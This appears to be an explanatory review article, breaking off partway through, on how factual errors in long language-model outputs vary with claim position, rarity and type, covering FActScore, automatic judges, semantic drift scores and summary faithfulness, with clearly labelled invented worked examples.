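# Where errors concentrate in long AI-generated text, by position, rarity and type of claim

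## Claims, errors and how they are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write long answers, summaries and reports that mix true and false statements, and the false ones tend to cluster. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, had people check machine-written biographies statement by statement, and found more errors in biographies of obscure people and in the later parts of the text. Researchers have also asked whether some kinds of content, such as dates or quotations, are wrong more often than others.

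This matters in practice because checking is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have one short biography checked. AI research agents now write much longer reports, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a report can contain hundreds of claims and that a single claim can take hours to verify. Their experts checked a sample of 40 claims per report, weighted towards the important and risky ones.

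When statisticians can check only a sample, they use strata to decide where to look. A stratum is a group of items (here, claims) that the checker defines before checking anything and then samples separately. Statistics Canada (2023) teaches the method in four steps: divide the population into homogeneous groups that don't overlap, allocate the sample among them, draw from each group independently, and compute the estimate. The grouping can use only information that is available beforehand. A business survey can separate restaurants from garages because the register lists each firm's trade. A fact-checker can likewise separate early claims from late ones, or claims with a date from claims without, but can't separate true claims from false ones before checking them.

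Do error rates differ reliably between claims when they are grouped by position in the text, rarity of subject and type? And are those differences consistent enough across models and subject areas that a checker could define the groups in advance?

### Splitting and scoring a text

Here is an invented biography, of the kind a chatbot might write about one Marta Lindqvist:

> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist from Uppsala. She studied at Lund University and taught there from 1899. Her book *Mosses of the North* came out in 1904 and won a gold medal. She died in 1938.

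A claim, which many papers call an "atomic fact", is a short statement containing one piece of information. The biography contains ten claims, and the source of evidence is an encyclopedia article. Both texts are invented.

| No. | Claim | Encyclopedia article | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lindqvist was Swedish | agrees | supported |
| 2 | She was a botanist | agrees | supported |
| 3 | She came from Uppsala | agrees | supported |
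| 4 | She studied at Lund University | has Uppsala University | not supported |
| 5 | She taught at Lund University | agrees | supported |
| 6 | She began teaching there in 1899 | agrees | supported |
| 7 | She wrote *Mosses of the North* | agrees | supported |
| 8 | The book came out in 1904 | has 1907 | not supported |
| 9 | The book won a gold medal | has nothing on this | not supported |
| 10 | She died in 1938 | agrees | supported |

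The chosen source supports seven of the ten claims, so the text's factual precision is 0.7 and its error rate, one minus the precision, is 0.3. An error here is any claim that the source does not support, so a true claim can count as an error. For example, Lindqvist may well have won the medal in claim 9.

Min and colleagues wrote this down as a formula. For a response $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$,

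$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The FActScore of a model $M$ is the average of $f$ over the prompts $x$ that the model answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\big]$$

FActScore averages over responses, so a short text counts as much as a long one. If the Lindqvist biography gets 7 of 10 claims right and another biography gets 38 of 40, the FActScore is (0.70 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.825, although 45 of the 50 claims, or 90%, have support. The average excludes refusals. The formula also doesn't reward coverage, so a model that stopped after the first sentence about Lindqvist would score a perfect 1.

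The formula assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions; pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model. A third label, "irrelevant", covers claims that stray from the subject or depend on an earlier error. For example, one biography said the singer Ylona Garcia had a role in a programme, which Wikipedia didn't support, so annotators labelled the claim that the programme is a TV show irrelevant. Irrelevant claims still lower the score because they count in the denominator. ChatGPT's published figures (50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant, 14.2% refusals) give its FActScore of 58.3% only if they are included.

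Whole sentences are too coarse to score because ChatGPT's averaged 4.4 claims each, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims. Another language model usually splits the text into claims, and by one measure it does this well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 machine-split claims by hand. One claim misstated the original text, and 13 made no sense out of context, typically because of an unclear "he" or "it".

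There is no agreed answer to how finely a text should be split into claims. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran several systems on a short text which states that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker produced four claims and VeriScore produced two. If the year were wrong, that one mistake would lower the score by a quarter under RefChecker and by half under VeriScore. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) also found that FActScores change with the splitting method. The method affects comparisons between types of claim too, because a splitter that leaves the year inside a longer claim produces no separate date claim to count.

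The number of claims also affects what "late in the text" means. Absolute position counts from the start, such as the tenth claim or the two-hundredth word. Relative position is a fraction of the text's length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so claim 8 of the Lindqvist biography is at 0.8. In the 2023 data, biographies averaged 26 claims when written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and 41 when written by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. The tenth claim was therefore at about 0.38 in an average InstructGPT biography and 0.25 in an average PerplexityAI one. Relative position lets researchers pool texts of different lengths, but the last tenth of a 100-word answer is a clause, while the last tenth of a 5,000-word report is several paragraphs. If errors rise along this scale, the rise alone doesn't show whether they depend on closeness to the end or distance from the start.

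### Accuracy and faithfulness

Whether a claim counts as an error depends on which source the checker chooses to compare it with. A claim is factually accurate if it agrees with what is known about the world, which checkers approximate with Wikipedia or the web. It is faithful if it is supported by the documents the model received with its task, such as an article to summarise. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) gives the example of placing the Eiffel Tower in London as a factual error, and of adding unsupported material to a summary of a passage as a lack of faithfulness.

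A claim can be true without being faithful to its source, and vice versa. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. When the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful. "Cape Town" would have been false but faithful. Error rates for summaries therefore measure something different from error rates for biographies written from memory, even when papers call both kinds of error "hallucination".

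### Error rate and share of errors

Papers on types of claim report two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the error rate within a type, for instance the fraction of all dates that are wrong. The other is the type's share of errors, the fraction of all errors that are dates. Invented counts from a batch of biographies show how far apart they can be:

| Type | Claims | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
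|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 600 | 48 | 8% | 53% |
| Dates | 200 | 30 | 15% | 33% |
| Quotations | 40 | 12 | 30% | 13% |
| All | 840 | 90 | 11% | 100% |

Names have the lowest error rate but account for more than half of the errors because there are so many of them. Someone with time to check 40 claims would find 12 errors if they checked the quotations, about 6 if they checked randomly chosen dates, or about 3 if they checked randomly chosen names.

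In symbols, let type $t$ have $n_t$ of the $N$ claims and an error rate $r_t$, against an overall rate $r$. Then

$$\text{share}_t = \frac{n_t}{N} \times \frac{r_t}{r}$$

A type of claim can make up a large share of errors because it is common or because it is often wrong, and only how often it is wrong helps a checker decide which claims to check first. Min and colleagues sort 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and find that in a third of them a word or two, such as a number, date or name, contradicts a single sentence in Wikipedia. That third is a share of errors, and calculating an error rate would also require counting the numbers, dates and names that were right.

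### Automatic judges

Hand-labelling doesn't scale, so many of the figures in this field come from automatic judges, usually a language model with some form of search, that decide whether a claim has support. FActScore's judge fetches five passages from the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject, then prompts a language model with the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" A later system, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), rewrites each claim to make sense alone, discards claims it rates irrelevant, then runs five Google searches per remaining claim and reasons over the results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAFE, which first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the claim fails that check, BAFE rewrites it and runs a single Google search.

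Zhao and colleagues compared the three on 786 claims from 18 biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. Three annotators who could search the whole internet labelled every claim, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
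| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's figure is low mostly because claims are checked against a single Wikipedia page, which leaves out some true facts. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, one claim was that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, and the film's own Wikipedia page says so, but Flaherty's page doesn't, so the judge marked it as an error. Splitting the text badly into claims adds to the problem, because a judge given only "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't know which film to look up. Min and colleagues had seen the problem on a smaller scale. They searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about rare people that Wikipedia did not support, and found that 3 were true.

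The comparison is somewhat unfair to FActScore, because its judge is designed to check only whether Wikipedia supports a claim, and the annotators were answering a broader question. It also matters that the team running the comparison built the winner. Still, 89% is respectable. All three annotators agreed on 685 of the 786 claims, so the average annotator sided with the majority about 96% of the time (a slightly inflated figure, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority).

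SAFE's mistakes come instead from using only the snippets on a search results page and never opening the pages themselves. It rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, because the evidence was in several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article but in none of the snippets. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with technical material, where the evidence may be in a table or a footnote. On about 120 claims from answers to research questions, SAFE agreed with people 94% of the time on whether a cited work existed and 82% on whether it contained what the answer attributed to it. The paper's own judge, which downloads and reads full texts, reached 97% and 88%.

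A judge can estimate average accuracy well even if it often misjudges single claims. Min and colleagues found that the best version of their judge came within two percentage points of the human FActScore for each model, largely because its wrongful acceptances and rejections cancelled out. Newer systems also track human scores closely. Across five language models, the scores from Liu and colleagues' system correlated with human scores at about 0.9 on ChatGPT biographies. But comparisons between groups of claims are reliable only if the mistakes cancel out within every group, and they may not.

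A judge's overall accuracy can hide how few unsupported sentences it catches. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 5,020 sentences with human labels. A basic version, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini with ten search snippets per sentence, was right 79% of the time. It accepted 95% of the supported sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. Those figures imply that about four in five sentences were supported, so a judge that accepted every sentence would have scored slightly higher. Adding a second round of searches on doubtful parts raised the share of unsupported sentences caught to 52%, while overall accuracy rose only to 82%.

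On research reports the bias is in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues found that SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, was right on 56% of claims and recognised only 41% of the supported ones, because snippet-based judges often default to "unsupported" when a search finds nothing. Their own judge, which uses whole documents and follow-up questions about each, reached 83% with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5.

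The human labels behind all these percentages are less reliable than they look, at least for expert material. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check claims in their own fields, and hid among them test claims with known answers, most of which were sentences with a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds, in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of successively stronger judges.

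## Position in text written from memory

When a language model writes without documents to draw on, its early claims tend to be more accurate than its later ones. The strongest evidence is still the set of biographies that Min and colleagues had people label in 2023. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages and prompted InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI with "Tell me a bio of" and each person's name. Freelancers labelled roughly 17,000 claims in total, an estimate based on the average numbers of claims and answers. All three systems had significantly lower precision in the later part of the text, although only InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote purely from memory, because PerplexityAI searched the web before answering.

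Min and colleagues suggested that facts such as nationality and profession come first and are common in training data. They also suggested that early errors lead to later ones, but when Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of biographies, the rest was no less accurate.

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, reused the human labels for the biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. They calculated the shares of supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims in each sentence, then averaged these shares over each fifth of the text. They measured position relative to the length of the biography, so the third sentence of six was at 50%. In ChatGPT's biographies, later sentences had more unsupported claims and fewer supported ones.

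These averages mix texts of different lengths. Under this rule the first sentence of a four-sentence biography is at 25%, so a text that short contributes nothing to the first band. If a model writes its shortest biographies about people it has little information on, the first band will look more accurate partly because the least accurate texts are missing from it. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 7.9 sentences, so the effect on its figures is probably small, but it is still a reason to look at the order of right and wrong claims within each text.

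### The semantic drift score

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured that order directly. They use "semantic drift" for the tendency of a text to move away from its subject and become less relevant, coherent or true. Their score measures how cleanly a single cut divides the text into a mostly correct beginning and a mostly incorrect remainder. The calculation goes as follows:

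1. List the text's $N$ claims in order, and let $s_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ has support and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Cut the list after claim $k$. Take the share of supported claims before the cut and the share of unsupported claims after it, and average the two.
3. Repeat this for every possible cut and keep the highest average. That is the score, and the cut that produces it is the drift point.

In symbols,

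$$\text{SD} = \max_{m \le k \le N-m} \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}(1-s_i)\right)$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of claims allowed on either side of the cut. The invented Lindqvist biography has ten claims, and claims 4, 8 and 9 lack support. With $m = 1$ there are nine possible cuts:

| Cut after claim | Supported before the cut | Unsupported after the cut | Average |
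|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 9 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 0.33 |

The best cut comes after claim 7, so the biography scores 0.76. It would score 1 if all three errors came at the end. A text with no errors, or with nothing but errors, scores 0.5 wherever the cut falls.

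Spataru and colleagues first scored 500 biographies by LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta. The average was 0.78, or 0.80 after they removed the 41 biographies that were entirely right or entirely wrong. They then ran the same test on six other models:

| Model | Claims per biography | Factual precision | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 51 | 42% | 77% |
| Falcon-7B | 42 | 25% | 77% |
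| Falcon-40B | 49 | 26% | 77% |
| InstructGPT | 58 | 38% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 46% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 54% | 78% |

The labels came from a version of FActScore's judge that ran on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. It counts true but off-topic claims as errors, so "Mariah Carey is a singer" counts as an error in a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea. Some of the measured drift is therefore a loss of relevance, and some is repetition. In a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand, LLaMA-2-70B correctly called her a former flight attendant, then kept repeating the pattern, calling her a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World.

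### What randomly ordered claims would score

The drift score uses whichever cut best separates supported claims before it from unsupported claims after it, and among many cuts at least one usually looks good by chance. A text with no clear separation will therefore usually score above the 0.5 or so that Spataru and colleagues expected, which makes the scores of 0.77 to 0.79 less high than they seem. Their figure would be right if the cut were fixed in advance. With 70% of claims supported and the errors scattered at random, the average share of supported claims before a fixed cut is 0.7 and the average share of unsupported claims after it is 0.3, and the mean of the two is 0.5.

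The Lindqvist biography shows how large this effect can be. Its seven supported and three unsupported claims have 120 possible orders. The average score across these orders is 0.72, and 45 of them score at least as high as the biography's 0.76. Such a score for a text this short is therefore no evidence that the text drifts.

Longer texts have the same problem. LLaMA-2-70B's biographies averaged 44 claims, about 45% of them supported, which is roughly 20 supported claims per text. If the first claim in such a text is correct, a cut directly after it leaves 100% of the claims before the cut supported and 24 of the 43 claims after it (56%) unsupported. Those two shares average 0.78, regardless of how the other 43 claims are ordered, and 0.78 is also the model's published average drift score. This may also partly explain why the drift score hardly differs between Falcon-7B, with a precision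 of 25%, and GPT-4, with more than twice that.

Spataru and colleagues checked whether chance could explain their high scores. They took the LLaMA-2-70B biographies that scored 0.75 or more, about 40% of the total, shuffled each biography's labels 1,000 times and recalculated the score each time. The comparison is fair because the shuffled texts are also scored at their best cut. The main text reports that the probability of a shuffle matching or beating the real score was below 0.02 on average. The appendix reports less than 0.02% of shuffles, a limit a hundred times lower.

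Even the larger figure rules out chance for the group as a whole, whether or not the researchers tested only biographies they had selected for high scores. If every biography had its claims in random order, these probabilities would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lowest 40% would average about 0.2. A good number of LLaMA-2-70B's biographies therefore run from mostly right to mostly wrong.

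The test doesn't show how large the effect is. It covers one model and gives no information about the other 60% of biographies. The researchers also didn't report the average score for shuffled texts, which readers need to judge the 77% to 79% in the table. It's unclear whether the test and the averages used the same minimum distance from the ends. The 40% in the test is close to the 45% that scored above 0.75 when the researchers required three claims on each side of the cut, which excludes cuts like the one after the first claim.

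### Where the drift begins

In 37% of LLaMA-2-70B's biographies, the drift point was within the first tenth of the claims, or the first four or five claims in an average biography. Only 34 biographies, fewer than 7%, had ten correct claims before the first wrong one. Across all the biographies, drift points were more common near the start and end than in between.

Choosing the best cut would produce some of this U-shape by itself. A side with only one or two claims can easily be all correct or all wrong by chance, so the best cut is often close to an end. To reduce this effect, Spataru and colleagues required a minimum number of claims on each side, and the distribution still peaked in the first tenth. The early peak is probably not just an artefact, but it's hard to say how much of it is real without the same distribution for shuffled texts.

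The researchers also calculated the effect of stopping the model exactly at the drift point. On average, this would leave 10 of the 44 claims, with 82% of them supported, compared with about 34% of the discarded claims. This gap of almost 50 percentage points is the most a fact-checker could gain from position, because finding the drift point requires the labels that the checker is trying to produce. A checker who has to choose a boundary in advance, such as the middle of the text, would often put a long run of errors in the "early" group. The drift score also varied with how well known the person was.

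### GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Mistral

Tu and colleagues extended their analysis of position to six models that were strong in 2024. They prompted each model for biographies of 500 people, removed refusals due to insufficient information, and sampled 100 of the remaining biographies per model. FActScore's automatic judge labelled the claims. On the human-labelled biographies, the judge's labels had closely matched the human trend across positions for all three systems, although their overall level differed from that of the human labels for PerplexityAI.

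| Model | Claims per biography | Answers removed | Change in precision along the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 12% | declines |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.5 | 30% | declines |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.0 | 42% | declines |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 45.9 | 17.2% | declines |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.8 | 0.4% | nearly flat |
| Mistral Large | 48.3 | 5.0% | nearly flat |

The removals mean that the models weren't writing about the same people. Claude 3 Opus refused to write 42% of the biographies, presumably those of the more obscure people, while Mixtral wrote almost all of them. The decline also appears for Claude and Gemini, which suggests that it isn't confined to people a model has almost no information about.

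The two models from Mistral AI are the exception. Their precision changed little across the bands, but the number of unsupported claims rose clearly towards the end, which Tu and colleagues treat as a sign of the same weakness. When precision is steady, a rising count means only that the later bands contain more claims, and only precision matters for deciding where to check. If the counts are totals per band, some of the rise could come from how sentences are divided into bands. An eight-sentence text, for instance, has one sentence in the first band and two in the last.

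### A study that found no rise in errors

Not every dataset shows the pattern. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether a model's internal activity reveals that a claim is false. One of their nine test datasets comes from WildHallucinations, a collection of 7,917 queries about subjects that real users ask about and that are missing from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the answers, and a larger model from the same family checked the claims against evidence included in the collection. The dataset had 46,605 claims, or 36,427 after the researchers removed vague ones such as "He rose to international fame."

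In an appendix on claim position, the researchers grouped answers by length: short (up to 6 claims), medium (7 to 12) and long (12 or more; the published boundaries overlap at 12). Using relative positions within each group, they found no systematic increase in errors toward the end.

This evidence against a decline is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The long group was too small for a significant result at any position, so the finding comes from answers with at most 12 claims. The significance tests compared methods of detecting false claims. No test compared the error rates of early and late claims, so "no systematic increase" is based only on how the curves look.

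Length is the most obvious explanation for the disagreement. The biographies in which other researchers found a decline averaged between 26 and 68 claims. A 12-claim answer would cover only the first third of an average ChatGPT biography from 2023. If accuracy falls with distance from the start, short answers may end before the fall is noticeable. However, Spataru and colleagues found that drift often begins within the first four or five claims. If that were equally true of short answers, drift should have been visible in at least the medium group.

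The effect of position may also depend on the kind of text. Biographies nearly always open with nationality, profession and date of birth, then move on to details that fewer sources mention. An answer about a product, a place or an organisation has no fixed order, so its first claims may be no easier to get right than its last.

The filter could also have changed the result, if the researchers applied it before they looked at position. It removed 21% of the claims, mainly those that don't name their subject. The first sentence of an answer usually gives the name and later sentences use "he" or "it", so the filter probably removed more late claims than early ones. For example, it removed "The album *Play* came out in 1999", which is true and quite specific, and fails only because it doesn't name the musician.

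The studies also checked claims against different evidence. Spataru and Tu and their colleagues used versions of FActScore's judge, which tends to reject true claims that are missing from the subject's Wikipedia page. If such peripheral facts come late in a biography, the measured decline in precision will be steeper than the real one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators of the 2023 biographies could search all of English Wikipedia and precision still fell in the later part.

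A study that ran the same model and judge on both kinds of prompt, with answers of equal length, would separate these explanations. So far, there is good evidence for the decline in biographies with a few dozen claims, but little reason to expect it in a general answer with ten claims.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) controlled the order of the facts. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half from among the most viewed and half from among the least viewed, and had an OpenAI model write five factual questions about each. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 from 2025, answered the five questions together in one reply and also one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies against the correct answers, and its grades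 matched a human annotator's on 94.8% of the combined replies.

Accuracy in the combined reply fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth, a drop of about five percentage points per question. Such a steep decline over a very short text is hard to reconcile with the flat curves for short WildHallucinations answers.

Position may not be the only cause, though, because the five questions weren't in random order. A model writing five questions about an article may well begin with the main facts and end with minor ones. The overall results are weak evidence of this. If all five questions were equally hard and only position mattered, the models should get at least 51% right when they answer each question alone, since every question is then the first. Most scored between 30% and 50%. Shuffling the questions, or reporting the accuracy of the separate answers for each of the five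 positions, would show how much of the decline is due to position.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) plots precision against claim position for biographies and other open-ended answers, and the curve for ordinary responses stays high throughout. But the plot shows cumulative precision, the share of all claims up to each position that are correct, so accuracy could still fall considerably near the end. For example, if 38 of the first 40 claims in a text are right but only 6 of the last 10, precision falls from 95% to 60%, while cumulative precision falls only from 95% to 88%.

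For frontier models, the closest measurement covers computed answers instead of remembered facts. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six tasks with long answers that a program can generate and check. The tasks included multiplying matrices and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). Each number or letter is marked right or wrong by exact comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. Across all six tasks combined, the models were more accurate early in the answer than late.

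The scoring method could produce part of this decline. Amit and colleagues compare each item of an answer with the item at the same position in the solution. A model that skips one letter of a DNA sequence and copies the rest perfectly will have almost every later letter in the wrong place, and only about one in four of them will match by chance. When the researchers tried a looser alignment, the results changed for some of the tasks. Biographies don't have this problem, because leaving out one fact doesn't make the next one false.

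## Position in summaries, document-based answers and stories

An error here is a claim that the supplied text doesn't support, even if the claim is true. Most summaries become less accurate towards the end, with the drop mainly in the last part rather than building up steadily. The model has the facts in its prompt and doesn't have to remember them, so running out of remembered facts isn't the only reason later claims in biographies are less accurate.

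### Summaries of long documents

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had several models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write). They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. Summaries were either long (up to 30% of the source's length) or standard (100 to 200 words). The researchers discarded outputs that repeated whole sentences or paragraphs.

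A small fact-checking model, MiniCheck, compared each claim with the source one piece at a time and kept the highest score, between 0 and 1. The researchers then cut each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. If $b_1$ to $b_5$ are these averages, the "sensitivity" of a model is

$$100 \times \left(\frac{b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4}{4} - b_5\right)$$

so a positive number means that the last fifth is less faithful than the rest. These are the results for long summaries of Wikipedia articles, averaged over the eight source lengths:

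| Model and judge | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, human labels | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MiniCheck | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MiniCheck | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.25 |
| GPT-4o mini, MiniCheck | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MiniCheck | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 4.75 |
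| Gemma 3 12B, MiniCheck | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 4.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MiniCheck | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | -0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, earlier judge | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 |

The human labels show a drop three times as large as MiniCheck's. For the longest sources, people judged 93% of the claims in the first fifth of Llama's summaries to be supported by the document, but only 65% in the last fifth. An error-prone judge shrinks differences between groups. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 50% of unsupported ones. If the true precision is $p$, the measured precision is $0.5 + 0.4p$, so a real drop of 16.5 points looks like 6.6. The human figure is noisy, though, varying between 6.75 and 24.5 points across the eight source lengths without a clear trend, which suggests a small sample.

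The size of the drop matters a lot to a checker. If each fifth contains the same number of claims, the last fifth of Llama's summaries has 36% of the errors according to the human labels, but only about 24% according to MiniCheck's scores, which is barely more than the 20% expected if errors were spread evenly.

It's also unclear which models don't get worse in the last fifth. The Mistral row comes from the paper's first version, which used a different automatic judge. In that version Mistral was the exception, and Qwen's last fifth was 7.2 points worse than the rest on average, close to Llama's 8.3. The revised version leaves out Mistral, and Qwen is the exception. The most obvious explanation is the change of judge. If that's right, the flat rows in the table may reflect the judges more than the models.

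The first version also gives Llama's scores for all four kinds of document, here again averaged over source lengths:

| Source | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
| Medical papers | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 8.2 |
| Scientific papers | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 6.0 |
| Government reports | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 5.4 |

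The last fifth is the worst in every row, but the first fifth is never the best. Opening sentences often describe a whole document in general terms, so a judge that compares claims with one piece of the source at a time may find no piece that supports them. The human labels, which cover only Wikipedia articles, don't show this weak start.

Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones to check whether any summary would get worse towards the end because writers put the important, easily checked points first. Llama's scores fell steadily to below 0.6 in the last fifth, whereas the human scores dipped around the middle and then recovered. So a decline isn't inevitable, at least in news summaries.

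### Distance from the start or closeness to the end

Comparing short and long summaries of the same sources helps show whether errors depend on distance from the start or closeness to the end. For 7,000-token Wikipedia articles, Llama's standard summaries averaged 279 words and its long ones 834. The last fifth of a standard summary, roughly words 223 to 279, scored 0.70 in the paper's first version. In a long summary, that range falls in the second fifth, which scored 0.79. The long summary's own last fifth, some 400 words later, scored 0.67.

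Closeness to the end therefore seems to matter more, at least for this model. The average drops in the last fifth also support this. Between standard and long summaries, the drop grew from 6.6 to 8.3 points for Llama but shrank from 9.7 to 8.4 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.8 to 0.7 for Mistral. The revised paper describes the problem as more severe in long summaries for every model except Qwen, with scores below 0.70 by the 45th sentence. That is compatible with a drop near the end, since the 45th sentence is also among the last.

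Research on models that describe images also suggests that length is not the only cause of errors in longer responses. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) cropped each image to a square with about a third of the original area. Separately, it put two sentences about the image in the prompt and asked for other details. Errors came earlier in the description in both cases. Both changes leave the model with less to describe, so perhaps errors begin when the obvious material runs out. A model writing a summary would be in the same position if it had covered the main points but still had words to fill.

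### Attention to the model's own text

When a language model produces a token, it gives a weight, known as attention, to each earlier token, including those in the source and in what it has written so far. Yang and colleagues suspected that attention shifts from the source to the summary as the summary grows. They divided the source and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and calculated the average attention weights between these blocks and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. The weights for the last sentence were nearly three times those for the other two in Llama, but all three were similar in Qwen.

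This is a correlation across two models that also differ in training data and design. The researchers also switched Qwen's sliding window attention on and off. This feature limits attention to a fixed number of recent tokens, here 16,000. Without it, the last fifth became worse at every length, and sensitivity rose by as much as 9.75 points.

But an 8,000-token source and a summary 30% as long add up to only 10,400 tokens. A 16,000-token window covers all of that, so it can't have reduced the model's attention to any of the text. The difference must have another cause, perhaps in how the software handles the two settings. Gemma 3 is also a problem for the explanation, because it ran with a much narrower window of 1,024 tokens and its last fifth was still 4.75 points worse than the rest.

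*Anchoring the Cache* (2026) provides better evidence because it changes what the model can attend to. Model components called retrieval heads fetch important information from the source. Its method removes some of the model's own output from the memory of these heads, which keeps their attention on the source. Hallucination scores fell by up to 5.48 points on average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. However, the experiments used compressed memory, which can itself greatly increase hallucination. An overall reduction also doesn't show that the ends of summaries improved more than the beginnings.

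In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues also cut 7,000-token articles into 2,048-token chunks, had Llama summarise each chunk and merged the partial summaries in stages. Sensitivity fell to 2.0, compared with 10.0 for ordinary long summaries of articles of that length. A checker who wants to use position to find errors therefore needs to know how a system produced its text, because two summaries of equal length may have their errors in different places.

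### Summaries of several documents

In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) studied summaries that combine two to ten documents. The documents were news articles and conversations that GPT-4o had written around lists of known facts. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, had to list all the information in the documents about a given subtopic in one-sentence bullet points. GPT-4o mini then compared the bullets with the known facts, and any bullet that matched none of them counted as hallucinated.

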